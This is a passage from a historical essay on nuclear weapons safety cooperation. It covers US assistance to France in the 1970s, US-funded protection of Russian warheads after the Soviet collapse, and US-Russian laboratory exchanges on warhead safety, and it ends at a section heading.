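The new order stretched the meaning of "safety". In *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, Kissinger told the departments to help France make underground tests safer and to encourage it to stop testing in the atmosphere, where explosions spread fallout. This was a reasonable aim, but it had little to do with preventing a stored warhead from going off by accident. The help also included instruments and other technology that would make the French test programme more effective, and countries test nuclear explosives mainly to develop better ones. The order implies more American influence on French policy than there was, since Galley had told Schlesinger in 1973 that France expected to move underground after its 1974 series. From June 1975, the safety programme therefore included some help with weapons development, which the joint committee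 knew about and which involved no Restricted Data.

The Pentagon had meanwhile exceeded its authority on missile cooperation. Around the end of 1974 it had accepted samples of material from French re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The French wanted the Americans to expose the samples to radiation from an underground explosion in Nevada, to find out whether they would survive Soviet defences. Ford's missile memorandum forbade this. Schlesinger asked the president to reconsider in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford*, which his office sent to the White House unsigned in July. He argued that the exposure involved no Restricted Data and no French warhead, that Britain already received the same service, and that France might prolong its atmospheric tests if the Americans refused. He also said that the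 Defense Nuclear Agency, which ran such tests, could pass the samples off as its own material.

An explosion due in October offered conditions that the Americans did not expect to create again for four or five years. In September Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed a compromise to Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. The Pentagon could expose the samples but must not tell the French that it had done so or what it had found. The two officials recognized that the French needed only a simple confirmation that their material was acceptable, and that an overenthusiastic Pentagon staff member could easily give it to them. Kissinger initialled his approval and wrote "See me" beside it.

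*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, of May 1976, listed the testing of re-entry vehicle material among the programmes under way with France. Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, suggested leaving the subject until officials had reviewed the whole policy, but Ford decided to raise the materials test with Giscard, who was then in Washington. Less than a year earlier the United States had forbidden the exposure, before allowing it in secret from the French.

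The samples reached Nevada through the missile programme, and no released paper shows that the safety talks served as a cover for them. When the French asked for a cover story for the missile talks, the only idea the Americans thought at all workable was to call them talks about tactical missiles. Cotter and Baron's safety channel was also separate from the missile channel. To this extent the two kinds of help were separate, and France could have been given safety help alone.

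But the same few people in the White House controlled both programmes, discussed them in the same papers, and slowed and revived them together. Rumsfeld's 1976 list puts nuclear safety fifth of six items, between research on materials and underground testing. He estimated that the whole programme of American help could save France three to five years and considerable expense, but didn't say how much of the saving came from safety. In AFP's *US secretly helped French nuclear program* (2011), Burr said it was unclear how much the French had benefited. Rumsfeld also worried that communists might enter a French government and gain access to what the Americans had shared. Kissinger dismissed the memorandum as Rumsfeld's attempt to protect himself, and the State Department's historians found no final version of the review he had asked for.

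### The Atomic Energy Act and Ullman's charge

The Atomic Energy Act allowed the United States to give an ally Restricted Data only under two conditions, which Schlesinger read aloud to Galley in 1973. The president had to determine that the disclosure would not pose an unreasonable risk. The ally also had to be taking part in an international arrangement with the United States and making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". Helping with warhead design or testing French warheads in Nevada would have required a formal programme of cooperation approved by Congress.

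France did have a 1961 defence agreement with the United States, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes With the Republic of France* (1961) records the hearing on it. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, American negotiators had meant the agreement to let French forces in NATO train with nuclear weapons. Those forces left the integrated command in 1966, and by 1973 the agreement was a poor basis for advice on France's own warheads. Schlesinger also told Galley that the joint committee would probably look hard at France's contribution to the common defence, and Laird had told Nixon that Congress would want solid evidence of French support. These concerns help to explain why the Pentagon pressed France at the same time to settle the 1966 claim and allow a wartime supply route across its territory.

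Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, made the cooperation public in *Foreign Policy* in 1989. He argued that American officials had circumvented the law by letting the French ask questions as in a game of twenty questions, according to the National Security Archive's account in History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear* (2011).

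The White House answered within days. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, it said that the 28 years of cooperation with France had been entirely consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. It accepted that the cooperation was confidential but objected to the word "covert", because both governments knew about it and it did not involve intelligence work. Both governments had known, but this is a narrow definition of "covert". The joint committee had also known about the safety talks, but Kissinger told Galley he intended to avoid anything that would have to go before Congress.

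The administration had a much stronger legal case for the safety talks than for negative guidance. Foster had excluded both classes of nuclear secrets from the safety talks, Congress's committee had heard the plan, and Ford's 1975 order repeated the ban on Restricted Data. Negative guidance had no similar defence, because an American expert's judgement that a warhead design will not work is hard to place outside Restricted Data. The administration's best argument is that a "no" reveals nothing the other side has not already disclosed. But the French were prepared to open all their atomic files to get such answers, which suggests that the answers revealed a good deal.

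Tertrais concludes that Washington may have violated the spirit of the law and at times its letter. He also writes that a 1985 amendment to the 1961 agreement brought the cooperation into line with American law, which implies that some of it had not been before. According to the 1989 White House statement, the amendment allowed the two countries to exchange some classified information on the safety, security and reliability of their nuclear activities and installations. This weakened the distinction that Nixon's two orders had drawn, because the same agreement now covered both help with preventing accidents and help with making weapons more likely to work when fired.

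The two governments updated the agreement in 1996, as both were adapting to a ban on nuclear tests. According to Tertrais, most of the cooperation on warheads came after 1975 and became much more of an exchange between equals. The details and present state of the relationship remain secret. *Between iconoclasm and historiographic leap* (2026), an essay on a French nuclear history blog, says only that the discussions may still be going on, especially about weapons safety. It raises the possibility that Vice President JD Vance's hostile remarks about the French and British arsenals could endanger the discussions, but gives no evidence that they have.

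### Whether the talks covered coded locks

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, citing Ullman, says that the Americans discussed coded locks with France, among other subjects. The official papers from the 1970s do not support this. Laird, Walsh and Kissinger all described the cooperation to their superiors without mentioning locks. Walsh's paragraph on safety is especially strong evidence because the government released it without cuts. It lists training and submarines as the subjects the French wanted to add to the talks.

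Ullman may still be right. He was writing in 1989 about a relationship that had continued to grow for more than a decade after those papers, and the 1985 amendment added security, which can also mean use control. The French also wanted advice on training the men who handled weapons, which is close to use control because the two-person rule and staff screening serve the same purpose as a lock. If the Americans did talk about locks in the early 1970s, Foster's limits would have confined them to what locks were for and how commanders managed the codes, much of which had been in print since McNaughton's speech. Foster's letter had forbidden them to discuss how to fit a lock inside a French warhead.

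## Protecting Russian warheads in transit and storage

US help to Russia after the Soviet collapse mostly involved equipment outside the warhead. An engineer can build a better fence or a stronger railcar without knowing how the weapon works, so the ban on sharing Restricted Data, which had kept the French talks away from warhead design, was hardly an obstacle. Russian secrecy was the greater obstacle. The defence ministry would not tell the Americans where its storage sites were or how many it had, and for years it accepted their equipment while keeping them out of the sites.

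### Thousands of warheads on trains

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were at hundreds of bases and storage sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, Soviet and Russian leaders had promised to return the short-range weapons to Russia, and in 1992 the other three states agreed to send back all warheads on their territory. Thousands of warheads therefore had to travel long distances by rail through countries in economic collapse.

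The Soviet state protected its weapons largely by watching its own people. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), an audit for Congress, describes closed cities, heavy surveillance of workers and severe punishment for breaking the rules. That system depended on a government that could pay its guards and frighten them. In the 1990s Russian soldiers often went months without pay, and a senior defence ministry official said in 1999 that the greatest threat to warheads came from insiders who knew the security arrangements.

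Congress responded in November 1991 with the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after two senators, which set aside $400 million of the defence budget. Woolf (2002), in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, reports that the administration of the first President Bush thought the programme premature and spent less than $30 million in its first year. Aid also had to wait until American officials had negotiated a legal agreement with each of the four states. Woolf quotes Heather Wilson, a former White House official, who said the blankets, containers and railcars came from "a laundry list compiled largely of notions picked up from cocktail party conversation".

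Russia had brought the short-range weapons home by the summer of 1992, at about the time it signed its agreement with Washington, so American equipment came too late for the first and most hurried journeys but helped with later ones. According to DVIDS, an American military news service, Russia moved more than 24,000 surplus warheads to central storage with American help, including over 3,300 from the other three states.

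The first shipments were for the railways. The Pentagon supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads from attack and 150 hardened containers that a thief could not easily open. It also paid for intrusion sensors, fire detectors and thermal insulation in 100 cargo railcars, and improved 15 railcars for guards. Some of this equipment also protected against accidents, since insulation makes a warhead less likely to burn.

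Later the Pentagon also paid for the train journeys. Russia's railway ministry taxed every train, and the defence ministry said it could not afford the tax. Between January 2002 and early 2003 the Pentagon paid for 153 trains, which it estimated carried two to three thousand warheads. It supported 45 trains in 2004 but only 24 in 2005, because shipments stopped from November 2004 to May 2005 while the two governments settled an American demand for more openness about the shipments.

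The figures below come from GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

| Help | Russian recipient | Sum or quantity | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blankets, containers, railcars, emergency equipment, rail charges | Defence ministry | About $409 million, 1992–2011 | 45 trains in 2008 |
| Three-layer fencing with sensors | 12th Main Directorate, the defence ministry's warhead custodians | 123 km, delivered from late 1997 | About a third installed by spring 2002 |
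| Fences, guard towers, gates and alarms | Navy, later also the missile forces | $374 million by September 2006 | 50 sites |
| Computerised warhead inventory | Defence ministry | $45 million committed by 2003 | Computers still in warehouses in 2003 |

The Pentagon also gave the 12th Main Directorate shooting ranges for its guards, polygraphs, and equipment to test the guards for drugs and alcohol. American officials told GAO that the Russians were using the tests and took the problem seriously.

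American and Russian officials designed an inventory system in 1995 to track all of Russia's nuclear weapons, because the Russian defence ministry had no central way of following warheads. In 2001 the ministry confined the system to warheads it planned to dismantle. That excluded every weapon still in service, and so the weapons that mattered most to Russian war plans. Anything the Americans learned from the system, or the Russians feared they might learn, would no longer include information about those weapons.

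### The dispute over access

The Pentagon and the Russian defence ministry began talking about storage sites in 1995. The Russians said they needed 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 locations, and the Pentagon bought it. The ministry agreed to install it at its own expense. By spring 2002 it reported installing 42 kilometres, without saying where. The Pentagon thought installation cost about $1 million a kilometre and would not pay for work it could not see.

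Fences were the simplest part of the plan. They slow down outsiders but do little to stop a guard or technician who already has a pass. Protecting against insiders required controls on who could enter each bunker and alarms that registered a door opening at the wrong time. Engineers had to tailor these to each site, at about $10 million per site, compared with about $1 million for a quick improvement to the perimeter. The Americans therefore needed to visit the sites, first to design the system and later to confirm that contractors had built it.

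The Americans asked to inspect the perimeter, gates and guard buildings, and said they did not need to enter the bunkers where the warheads were kept. The 12th Main Directorate still refused, except at two sites that it used for demonstrations. It regarded the number and location of its sites as secret, and a visitor could also learn where the guards stood and how quickly they arrived, which would help a thief or an enemy.

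The Russian navy was far more welcoming. It had asked the American Department of Energy for help in 1998, and by January 2003 the department had improved 33 of the 36 sites on the navy's list, though it had not visited nine of them. To explain the difference, American officials suggested that Russian officers may have found the Energy Department's civilians easier to admit than the Pentagon's military staff, and that Russian law may have treated the 12th Main Directorate's stores as more sensitive. It probably also helped that the navy had chosen the sites itself.

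GAO's auditors met the same resistance. In 2002 they saw fences, towers and gates at two naval sites, but the atomic energy ministry kept them out of two of its sites because their names were not on an agreed list. When they returned for GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the ministry's successor, Rosatom, refused them entry to all its facilities after they had landed in Russia. The defence ministry turned down a visit to a naval warhead site near Murmansk because of military exercises. Congress therefore had to judge the programme partly on the work of auditors who could not see much of it.

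### How the two sides got round it

The Pentagon built a centre near Moscow where Americans could demonstrate fences, sensors and alarms, and staff from both countries could test them, away from real warhead storage sites. After $35 million of testing, there was still no site where the equipment could be installed. Russia passed a law in spring 2002 that permitted access to the sites, and the two defence ministries then spent months arguing over procedures. On 21 February 2003 they signed an agreement that gave American representatives limited access to sites where the Russian ministry asked for help.

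At their summit in Bratislava in February 2005, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin promised to speed up the work, and Russia then offered 15 more sites. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) gives the deadline as 31 December 2008. By September 2006 the two American departments had spent about $920 million and equipped 62 of a planned 97 warhead sites. Both later reported finishing installation by the end of 2008.

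The Pentagon had not completed a full security system at any Russian warhead store by the end of 2002, but it had finished 12 sites by September 2006. This change is good evidence that access had been the main obstacle. *The Story Behind U.S. Access to Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage Sites* (Moon, 2021) says American teams had unprecedented access from 2003 to 2012 because the programme never set out to see the weapons or gather intelligence on them. Moon worked on the American side and naturally credits its good faith. That good faith was probably necessary, but the Americans had been asking for the same modest access since the 1990s, and the Russians granted it only after a new law, an offer of far more money and some high-level pressure.

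At sites holding uranium and plutonium, the Energy Department sometimes accepted photographs and video in place of a visit. Rosatom refused even this at the two plants where Russia assembles and dismantles warheads. In 2004 the department had shown senior Russian officials Pantex, the American plant that does the same work, hoping for a visit in return. Rosatom refused the visit and also turned down help that required no access. Russia evidently considered a few sites too secret to accept help there on any terms.

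American policy also left gaps in protection. Of the 33 naval sites improved by January 2003, 24 were operational, such as piers where crews loaded warheads onto submarines. That month, Washington barred help to most operational sites because it feared making Russian forces more capable. The Energy Department stopped after the first, cheaper round of work at many of them, so some sites where warheads were closest to use got better fences but no American protection against insiders. Limiting help to de-mated warheads avoided supporting Russian deployment, but it excluded weapons that a thief or a rogue crew might reach.

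In 2003 the Pentagon hesitated to replace Russia's worn-out warhead railcars because new ones could carry warheads to missile bases as easily as to dismantlement plants. It later agreed to buy up to 100 and checked that Russia destroyed old ones, 38 of them by about 2009. Russia received safer transport with little or no increase in the number of warheads it could move.

### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

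Opponents in Congress had argued from the start that the Soviet Union would spend the money it saved on new weapons. Representative Gerald Solomon said in 1996, "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". In January 2001, during his confirmation for a second term as defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld similarly objected to Russia asking for more dismantlement money while it built new weapons. According to Woolf's account of these debates, supporters pointed out that Russia received equipment and expertise for particular jobs, and argued that without the aid it would have neglected its old weapons and modernised anyway.

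The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because a government that is given a fence can save the price of one even if it receives no cash. The rail charges were also close to cash, since the Pentagon was paying a tax to one Russian ministry on behalf of another.

The aid freed Russian money for other uses only where Russia would otherwise have bought the same thing itself. It almost certainly would not have bought the fencing. The defence ministry received 123 kilometres of it free and left most of it uninstalled for years because it could not afford contractors, so the gift freed very little money. The railway aid is harder to judge. Russia insisted that it could dismantle its warheads without help, and it would have had to move them to do so. It would probably have run some of those trains at its own expense, though perhaps not as many or as safely.

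The objection is strongest for the destruction of missiles, bombers and their launchers, which by 2012 had received about $2.4 billion across the four states, more than a quarter of the Pentagon's Nunn-Lugar money. Russia had promised in the START I arms control treaty to cut these forces, and Clinton administration officials did not dispute that it could probably have paid for the cuts itself. They argued that the aid made the cuts faster and safer. Some of the aid may well have left Russia with more to spend on its newer missiles.

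The warhead work cost less, at $920 million by 2006, or roughly $80 million a year, and American contractors took part of that. In the mid-1990s the United States was spending about $8 billion a year on its own strategic forces. Russia's budget was much smaller, so $80 million went further there, but even if Moscow had saved every dollar, it could not have paid for much of a missile programme. Russia did continue to modernise during these years, as a House committee complained in 1998, but it would probably have done so without the aid, because Moscow gave new missiles priority over guarding old warheads.

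Congress tried to control Russian behaviour by attaching conditions to the aid. Each year the president had to certify that Russia was committed to goals such as obeying arms control agreements, respecting human rights and avoiding excessive modernisation. In January 2002 the second Bush administration refused to certify Russian compliance with arms control, which stopped new warhead security contracts for eight months. Finlay and Rojansky, two Washington analysts who wanted the United States to offer Pakistan a similar programme, say that Moscow resented the conditions and that there is little evidence they achieved their aims. The delay harmed American interests, because the United States was paying to guard the warheads out of fear of what could happen if one were stolen.

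### What the work achieved, and how it ended

In 2007, GAO raised the worry that Russia might not maintain fences it would not have bought itself. At one site that held nuclear material, the Energy Department finished its work in 1998, could not return from 1999 to 2002, and then found the equipment in such disrepair that it had to spend about $800,000 on it. The Americans and the Russian defence ministry had not agreed on any visits to check upkeep at 44 permanent warhead storage sites. They had built a training and maintenance centre near Murmansk, and planned others, so that Russian troops could look after the equipment themselves.

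GAO's audits are the best independent evidence of what the programme achieved, and they support a favourable but qualified assessment. Dozens of warhead sites gained fences, alarms and better guard posts. The auditors also found that the Energy Department was counting buildings that held nuclear material as "secure" after only a first round of work. That is a reason for caution about the departments' later claim to have finished work at every warhead site. No government has confirmed the theft of a Russian warhead, but nobody can tell how many thefts the equipment prevented.

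The programme made it safer to move Russian warheads to the dismantlement plants, but some accounts overstate what it did. Finlay and Rojansky write that it "eliminated more than 7,000 nuclear warheads". Moon (2017), in *The impact of CTR programs on reducing the threat from nuclear weapons*, lists 7,522 warheads as "deactivated" as of February 2010, meaning that Russia had taken them off their missiles and bombers. Critics had complained since the 1990s that the programme never verified the dismantlement of a single warhead, and the Clinton administration replied that the programme had never set out to dismantle warheads directly.

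As the Russian economy recovered, Moscow became less willing to accept help. A deputy head of Rosatom said in September 2006 that Russia no longer needed American money and found it easier to pay for its own projects. Russia let the Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013. According to GAO, it ended nearly all remaining nuclear security cooperation in 2014, after its aggression in Ukraine and the American diplomatic response. Majorities in both houses of Congress, like Putin, had come to regard the programmes as unnecessary, according to a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The break also hurt the joint work of American and Russian weapons laboratories on protective systems.

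Since then Americans have had no direct way to check the sites. Equipment that contractors installed by 2008 was at least 17 years old by the end of 2025, and sensors and computers rarely last that long. Russia can afford to replace them and has strong reasons to do so, but only Russian officials know whether it has. The dangers have also changed. In 2023 Putin announced that Russia had moved warheads back to Belarus, from which it had withdrawn the last Soviet ones in 1996. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones launched from lorries inside Russia damaged bombers at several air bases. No warhead store was among the targets, but the drones flew over the kind of perimeter fence that the United States had spent years trying to get Russia to put up.

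## Joint work by American and Russian weapons laboratories

American and Russian engineers who designed nuclear weapons visited each other's laboratories and tested alarms for warhead containers together, even while the Russian defence ministry kept Pentagon officials out of its warhead stores. Their work was much more closely connected to the weapons than that of the contractors who put up fences. Neither government would let them reveal how its warheads worked, so they had to find useful subjects they could discuss without describing a warhead.

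Nearly everything outsiders know about this work comes from the people who did it. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory when the contacts began, edited their recollections in the two-volume *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). One chapter, now online as *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker 2023), brings together 22 specialists and officials, eleven from each country, who spoke or wrote between 2012 and 2015, mostly with pride. Their praise for one another should be discounted somewhat, but they also criticise their own governments and disagree about why the work ended.

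### First contacts

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked side by side because of a disagreement about how to measure nuclear explosions. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but had still not ratified it by 1986, Hecker recalled in an interview for the Nuclear Museum. In May 1988 their foreign ministers agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would explode a device at its own test site while teams from both took measurements, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

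The size of an explosion can be measured by tracking its shock wave with cables near the device. Soviet scientists worried that the cables would also pick up electromagnetic signals that could reveal secrets. Evgeny Avrorin, of the Snezhinsk weapons laboratory, recalled that at first it was hard to explain this concern without giving away a secret. The two sides agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. Each could then check the size of the other's explosion without collecting anything more.

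According to the James Martin Center's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, thought the personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the measuring techniques. The contact led to further exchanges. Scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore visited Snezhinsk and Sarov, the closed cities where Russia designs its warheads, in 1990 and 1991, and the laboratories' directors exchanged visits in February 1992. Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, turned down its invitation because its managers feared trouble in Congress.

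In December 1992 Russian specialists came to Sandia and Los Alamos to discuss containers and storage for nuclear material. At Los Alamos they asked to speak privately about dismantling warheads. They said the work was going to plan, but some problems might slow it and limited cooperation might help. Rady Ilkaev, of Sarov, named several subjects and warned that both sides would have to manage such sensitive talks carefully. Paul White, of Los Alamos, took the request to Washington but received no answer.

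The laboratories decided to start with a proposal that officials would find hard to refuse. Sandia set aside $1 million for contacts with the Russians, and its engineer David Nokes proposed a series of symposia on safety and security that would avoid anything specific to weapons. Nokes recalled that a few people in Washington were willing to approve the idea and nobody was willing to reject it. In July 1993 six Americans met about thirty Russians in Ekaterinburg, where the hosts greeted them with a shout of "Colleagues!" The two groups agreed on topics and planned a shared glossary, since engineers who use the same word for different things can unintentionally alarm each other.

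The James Martin Center's *Symposia* describes the four meetings that followed. More than 170 experts attended the first, in Snezhinsk in October 1993, on estimating risk and on the "abnormal environments", such as fires and crashes, that a weapon might meet. Later meetings dealt with accident-resistant containers, hazardous materials and the safety of chemical explosives. Weapons engineers can discuss their work on these subjects in general terms, for example by explaining how to estimate the chance that a lorry fire will burn through a container without saying what is in it.

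The symposia also reassured the officials responsible for preventing leaks. Rodion Voznyuk, of Snezhinsk, said they showed his side's security staff that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. This probably helped the later agreement as much as the friendships that participants remember, because scientists need permission to speak to foreign colleagues, even those they trust, and the officials who grant it judge by whether earlier conversations caused trouble.

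### The terms of the 1994 exchange

Russia proposed a draft agreement in October 1993, and after three short rounds of negotiation the energy ministers signed it in Moscow on 16 December 1994. The *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety and Security* (1994), usually known as the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, allowed the two countries to share only unclassified information, so the work did not require the special procedure that American law sets for sharing Restricted Data.

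The negotiators also created a middle category for information that was unclassified but sensitive. When one side marked information this way, the other had to limit how many people saw it and could not pass it to a third country without consent. Olga Vorontsova, of Sarov, described three resulting kinds of information: some that neither side could exchange, some that only American and Russian specialists could share, and some that could go anywhere. Most of the exchange took place in the middle category, and she counted the procedures for handling it among the programme's achievements.

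A joint steering committee approved the programme. Its members came from the American Energy and Defense departments and from Russia's atomic energy and defence ministries, and it took decisions by consensus, so any of the four could block a project. The agreement ran for five years, with further five-year extensions if both sides agreed in writing, and either could leave at six months' notice. Three working groups, each with an American and a Russian chairman, divided up the subjects:

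| Working group | Leading laboratories | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security during dismantlement | Los Alamos and Sarov | A workshop on safe dismantlement in Sarov, June 2000 |
| Protection of warheads by external means | Sandia and the Institute of Automatics, Moscow | Containers, transport protection, monitoring of stored warheads |
| Sensitive information and emergency response | Livermore and Snezhinsk | A workshop on nuclear accidents in Sarov, June 1997 |

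Participants at the 1997 workshop discussed how each country organises its response to an accident, how to predict the consequences, and how to handle a damaged weapon safely. Under the agreement, the two countries would also review published material about warhead design and recommend what people should and should not publish. Both had an interest in secrecy, since a careless publication in either country could help a new nuclear state or a terrorist.

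Each side was supposed to pay its own costs unless the two agreed otherwise in writing. In practice the American side paid for much of the Russian work, though Sarov paid for some projects itself. Vorontsova compared the inequality to the sword of Damocles. Yuri Barmakov, who directed the Moscow institute, said curiosity and money first drew his staff in, and even modest contracts were a great help in the 1990s. Money cannot explain all of the Russian interest, however. Barmakov said his institute turned more towards the scientific problems as its finances improved, just when the American laboratories were offering less.

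The Russians also believed that the Americans had broken a promise. In 1996 President Clinton approved cooperation on the science of keeping weapons reliable without nuclear tests, and the two governments signed a protocol in Moscow that June. The Russians had understood from a meeting between the two energy ministers that they would receive modern high-speed computers, but American export rules forbade it. According to Jerry Freedman, who handled the protocol for the Energy Department, the matter remained a sore point for years. Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who worked with the Russians on unclassified science, has also written that the United States rebuffed Russian proposals and failed to keep promises.

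### TOBOS and the mock warhead store

Like the Pentagon's stalled inventory system, the most developed joint project was meant to verify that stored warheads were in place and that nobody had interfered with them. In 1998 Sandia and the Institute of Automatics, its nearest Russian equivalent, began planning experiments. They could not use a working warhead store, so the institute refitted a building in southern Moscow to imitate one. Testing there began in December 1999, according to *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, engineers from the two laboratories.

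A test began when a lorry arrived with a container. Staff unloaded it with a crane, wheeled it into a reception room, inspected it and checked its contents. They then attached a monitoring device, entered the container in the store's inventory and moved it into a vault under strict access rules. Once they had locked the vault, the devices regularly signalled to an alarm station on the site, and to the institute's main laboratory about 15 kilometres away, whether each container was secure and present. An officer watching the screens would know if anyone moved or opened a container, and a commander could count his warheads without sending men into the vault.

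Russian weapons institutes and commercial firms designed the system, called AMIS, although Sandia had a device, T-1, that did much the same job. The Russian military had good reasons to want Russian equipment. American electronics on a live warhead's container would have reported regularly from inside a store. The 12th Main Directorate, which had custody of the ministry's warheads, would not disclose that store's location. Its officers would also have had to satisfy themselves that the device was not collecting or sending anything else, a worry similar to the one Soviet scientists had raised about cables in 1988. Russian firms could also repair Russian equipment without American help.

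The Moscow institute therefore tested Sandia's T-1, Sandia tested the institute's AMIS, and each found that the other's system worked. This somewhat resembled the negative guidance that Kissinger had offered France, except that both sides submitted a device for criticism. Because the devices went on the container, neither side had to show the other a warhead.

Real stores and their contents remained off limits. Readings from real warheads were also sensitive, because the radiation that comes through a container can reveal what is inside. The Moscow institute planned to use radiation detectors with built-in protection for such data. These instruments can confirm that a container's contents match its label while hiding the detailed measurement from the operator. After the agreement had lapsed, *Multi-aspect System for Measurement of Attributes of Fissile Materials and Explosives* (Kostenko,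 Rubanenko and colleagues, 2007) presented work that Snezhinsk and Sandia had done on identifying such materials.

TOBOS, whose Russian initials stand roughly for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems", was the project to move AMIS from the laboratory to the military. The 12th Main Directorate offered sites at a defence ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg, where specialists tested versions for storage, lorries and trains. American and Russian military agencies both took part, and Andrey Sviridov, of the Moscow institute, believed this was the only project under the exchange in which they did. In the same years the directorate was refusing American visits to most of its stores, but it could be more open at a research centre, where an American would learn little about how Russia guarded its operational weapons.

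Sviridov says that after TOBOS ended, work went ahead on installing some of the technologies at defence ministry facilities. This suggests that parts of the system entered service, but he doesn't say which parts or at how many sites. He helped to build the system, and no outsider has confirmed his account. Published papers add little. The American catalogue entry for *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads (TOBOS) draft* (2004) has no abstract.

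If Sviridov is right, TOBOS went further than the Pentagon's inventory system, most likely because Russian officers could inspect every component of a Russian system and decide for themselves where to use it. The drawback for the Americans was that they could not check how the equipment they had helped develop was used.

### Talking around the inside of a warhead

The agreement covered protection of warheads "through external means", which excluded locks that disable a weapon when someone tampers with it, because they sit deep inside the warhead. At Livermore, "surety" meant safety, security and use control together, and William Bookless, who led the laboratory's programme on all three, went to Russia for the early talks (James Martin Center's *Surety Symposia Photos*). But the symposia covered only safety and security. None of the 22 people in Hecker's roundtable mentions discussing coded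 locks.

The American and Russian engineers could still work on the dangers that use-control locks guard against. A monitor on a container warns guards that someone has opened it, which gives them a chance to stop a theft, but it cannot disable a stolen weapon. The engineers also discussed human reliability and the threat from insiders, which Vorontsova said had been unthinkable in Soviet times. Each side could describe how it supervised people without disclosing anything about its warheads.

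When discussions came closer to weapons themselves, the scientists kept to general principles. Before Arkady Brish, a veteran Soviet weapons designer, lectured at Sandia in the early 1990s, Mikhailov told him that he could explain broad approaches but not details. Ryabev, the deputy atomic energy minister who supervised much of the cooperation, said that professionals with many years' experience knew where the boundaries were. His judgement is more credible than a junior scientist's would be, because he vetted projects. But it also implies that the system depended on experts who knew the secrets well enough to avoid revealing them.

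The June 2000 workshop in Sarov dealt most directly with the warhead itself. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* quotes a Russian engineer who told the audience, "Nuclear weapons stink when taken apart." Explosive in old warheads can stick to other parts, which makes dismantling them dangerous. Livermore specialists described how they dissolved it with a solvent, and the Russians said the Americans had given them a gift. The Russians could try the technique without telling the Americans anything about Russian weapons, whereas the French had needed to describe their designs before an American could criticise them.

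The workshop also reassured the Americans, much as the safety talks with France had. John Ruminer, who led their delegation, left confident that Russian safety procedures for dismantlement were as strict as his own, including the paperwork. But presentations at a single workshop could show only that the Russian engineers had good procedures, not that workers at the plants always followed them.

### Extension, decline and lapse

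The two governments renewed the agreement in 2000 and extended it to warhead dismantlement, in what White calls a deliberately ambiguous statement. With more money, they were soon running dozens of workshops and projects on how an inspector could confirm that a country was taking a warhead apart. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russian specialists wrote to their American colleagues to express sympathy, and the two sides later started more than 36 projects on nuclear terrorism, according to the James Martin Center's *Nuclear Weapons*.

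Much of this work was useful, but it weakened the agreement. The Sandia engineers in Hecker's roundtable say that arms control, disarmament and a growing number of other laboratories crowded out the original work on safety and security. They had an interest in saying so, since the new subjects took money and attention from their own, but Russian participants give similar accounts. Voznyuk recalled that his authorities rejected joint computer modelling of dismantlement, and that "transparency" and "arms control" were hard to discuss without becoming specific. An engineer can share a better way to protect a container while revealing little about the warhead, but he can't convince a foreign inspector that he has dismantled a particular warhead without letting the inspector learn something about it.

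When the agreement expired in 2005, many Americans blamed a general Russian tightening of security, while others, including some Russians, blamed new American demands over liability for accidents. The 1994 text barred lawsuits over damage from using the exchanged information, but by 2005 the laboratories were also paying for contract work. Freedman says worries about liability were already making contracts harder to approve on both sides by the start of fiscal year 2003. Vorontsova says the Americans proposed separate documents on liability and intellectual property in 2006, but long legal discussions produced no basis for new contracts.

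The liability dispute probably hastened the end, but it does not look like the main cause. In 2003 politicians told Voznyuk's laboratory to sign no new contracts, two years before the agreement expired and three before the Americans proposed the new documents. If Moscow had valued the exchange as it had in 1994, the two governments could probably have settled the wording, as the Russian defence ministry and the Pentagon did when they agreed on access to warhead stores in 2003. Roger Hagengruber, who had set up Sandia's original fund, blames Washington more than Moscow. He says the American government wasted money, and companies and former officials exploited the work for private gain, which encouraged Russia's security service to take a harder line.

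Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished the old ones by 2009. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, proposed dropping the expanded wording and negotiating a separate agreement on basic and applied research. The two governments signed an agreement on nuclear research in 2013, but Russia suspended it in 2016 as relations deteriorated. The techniques for checking dismantlement, in White's words, "remain on the shelf".

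### What the cooperation left behind

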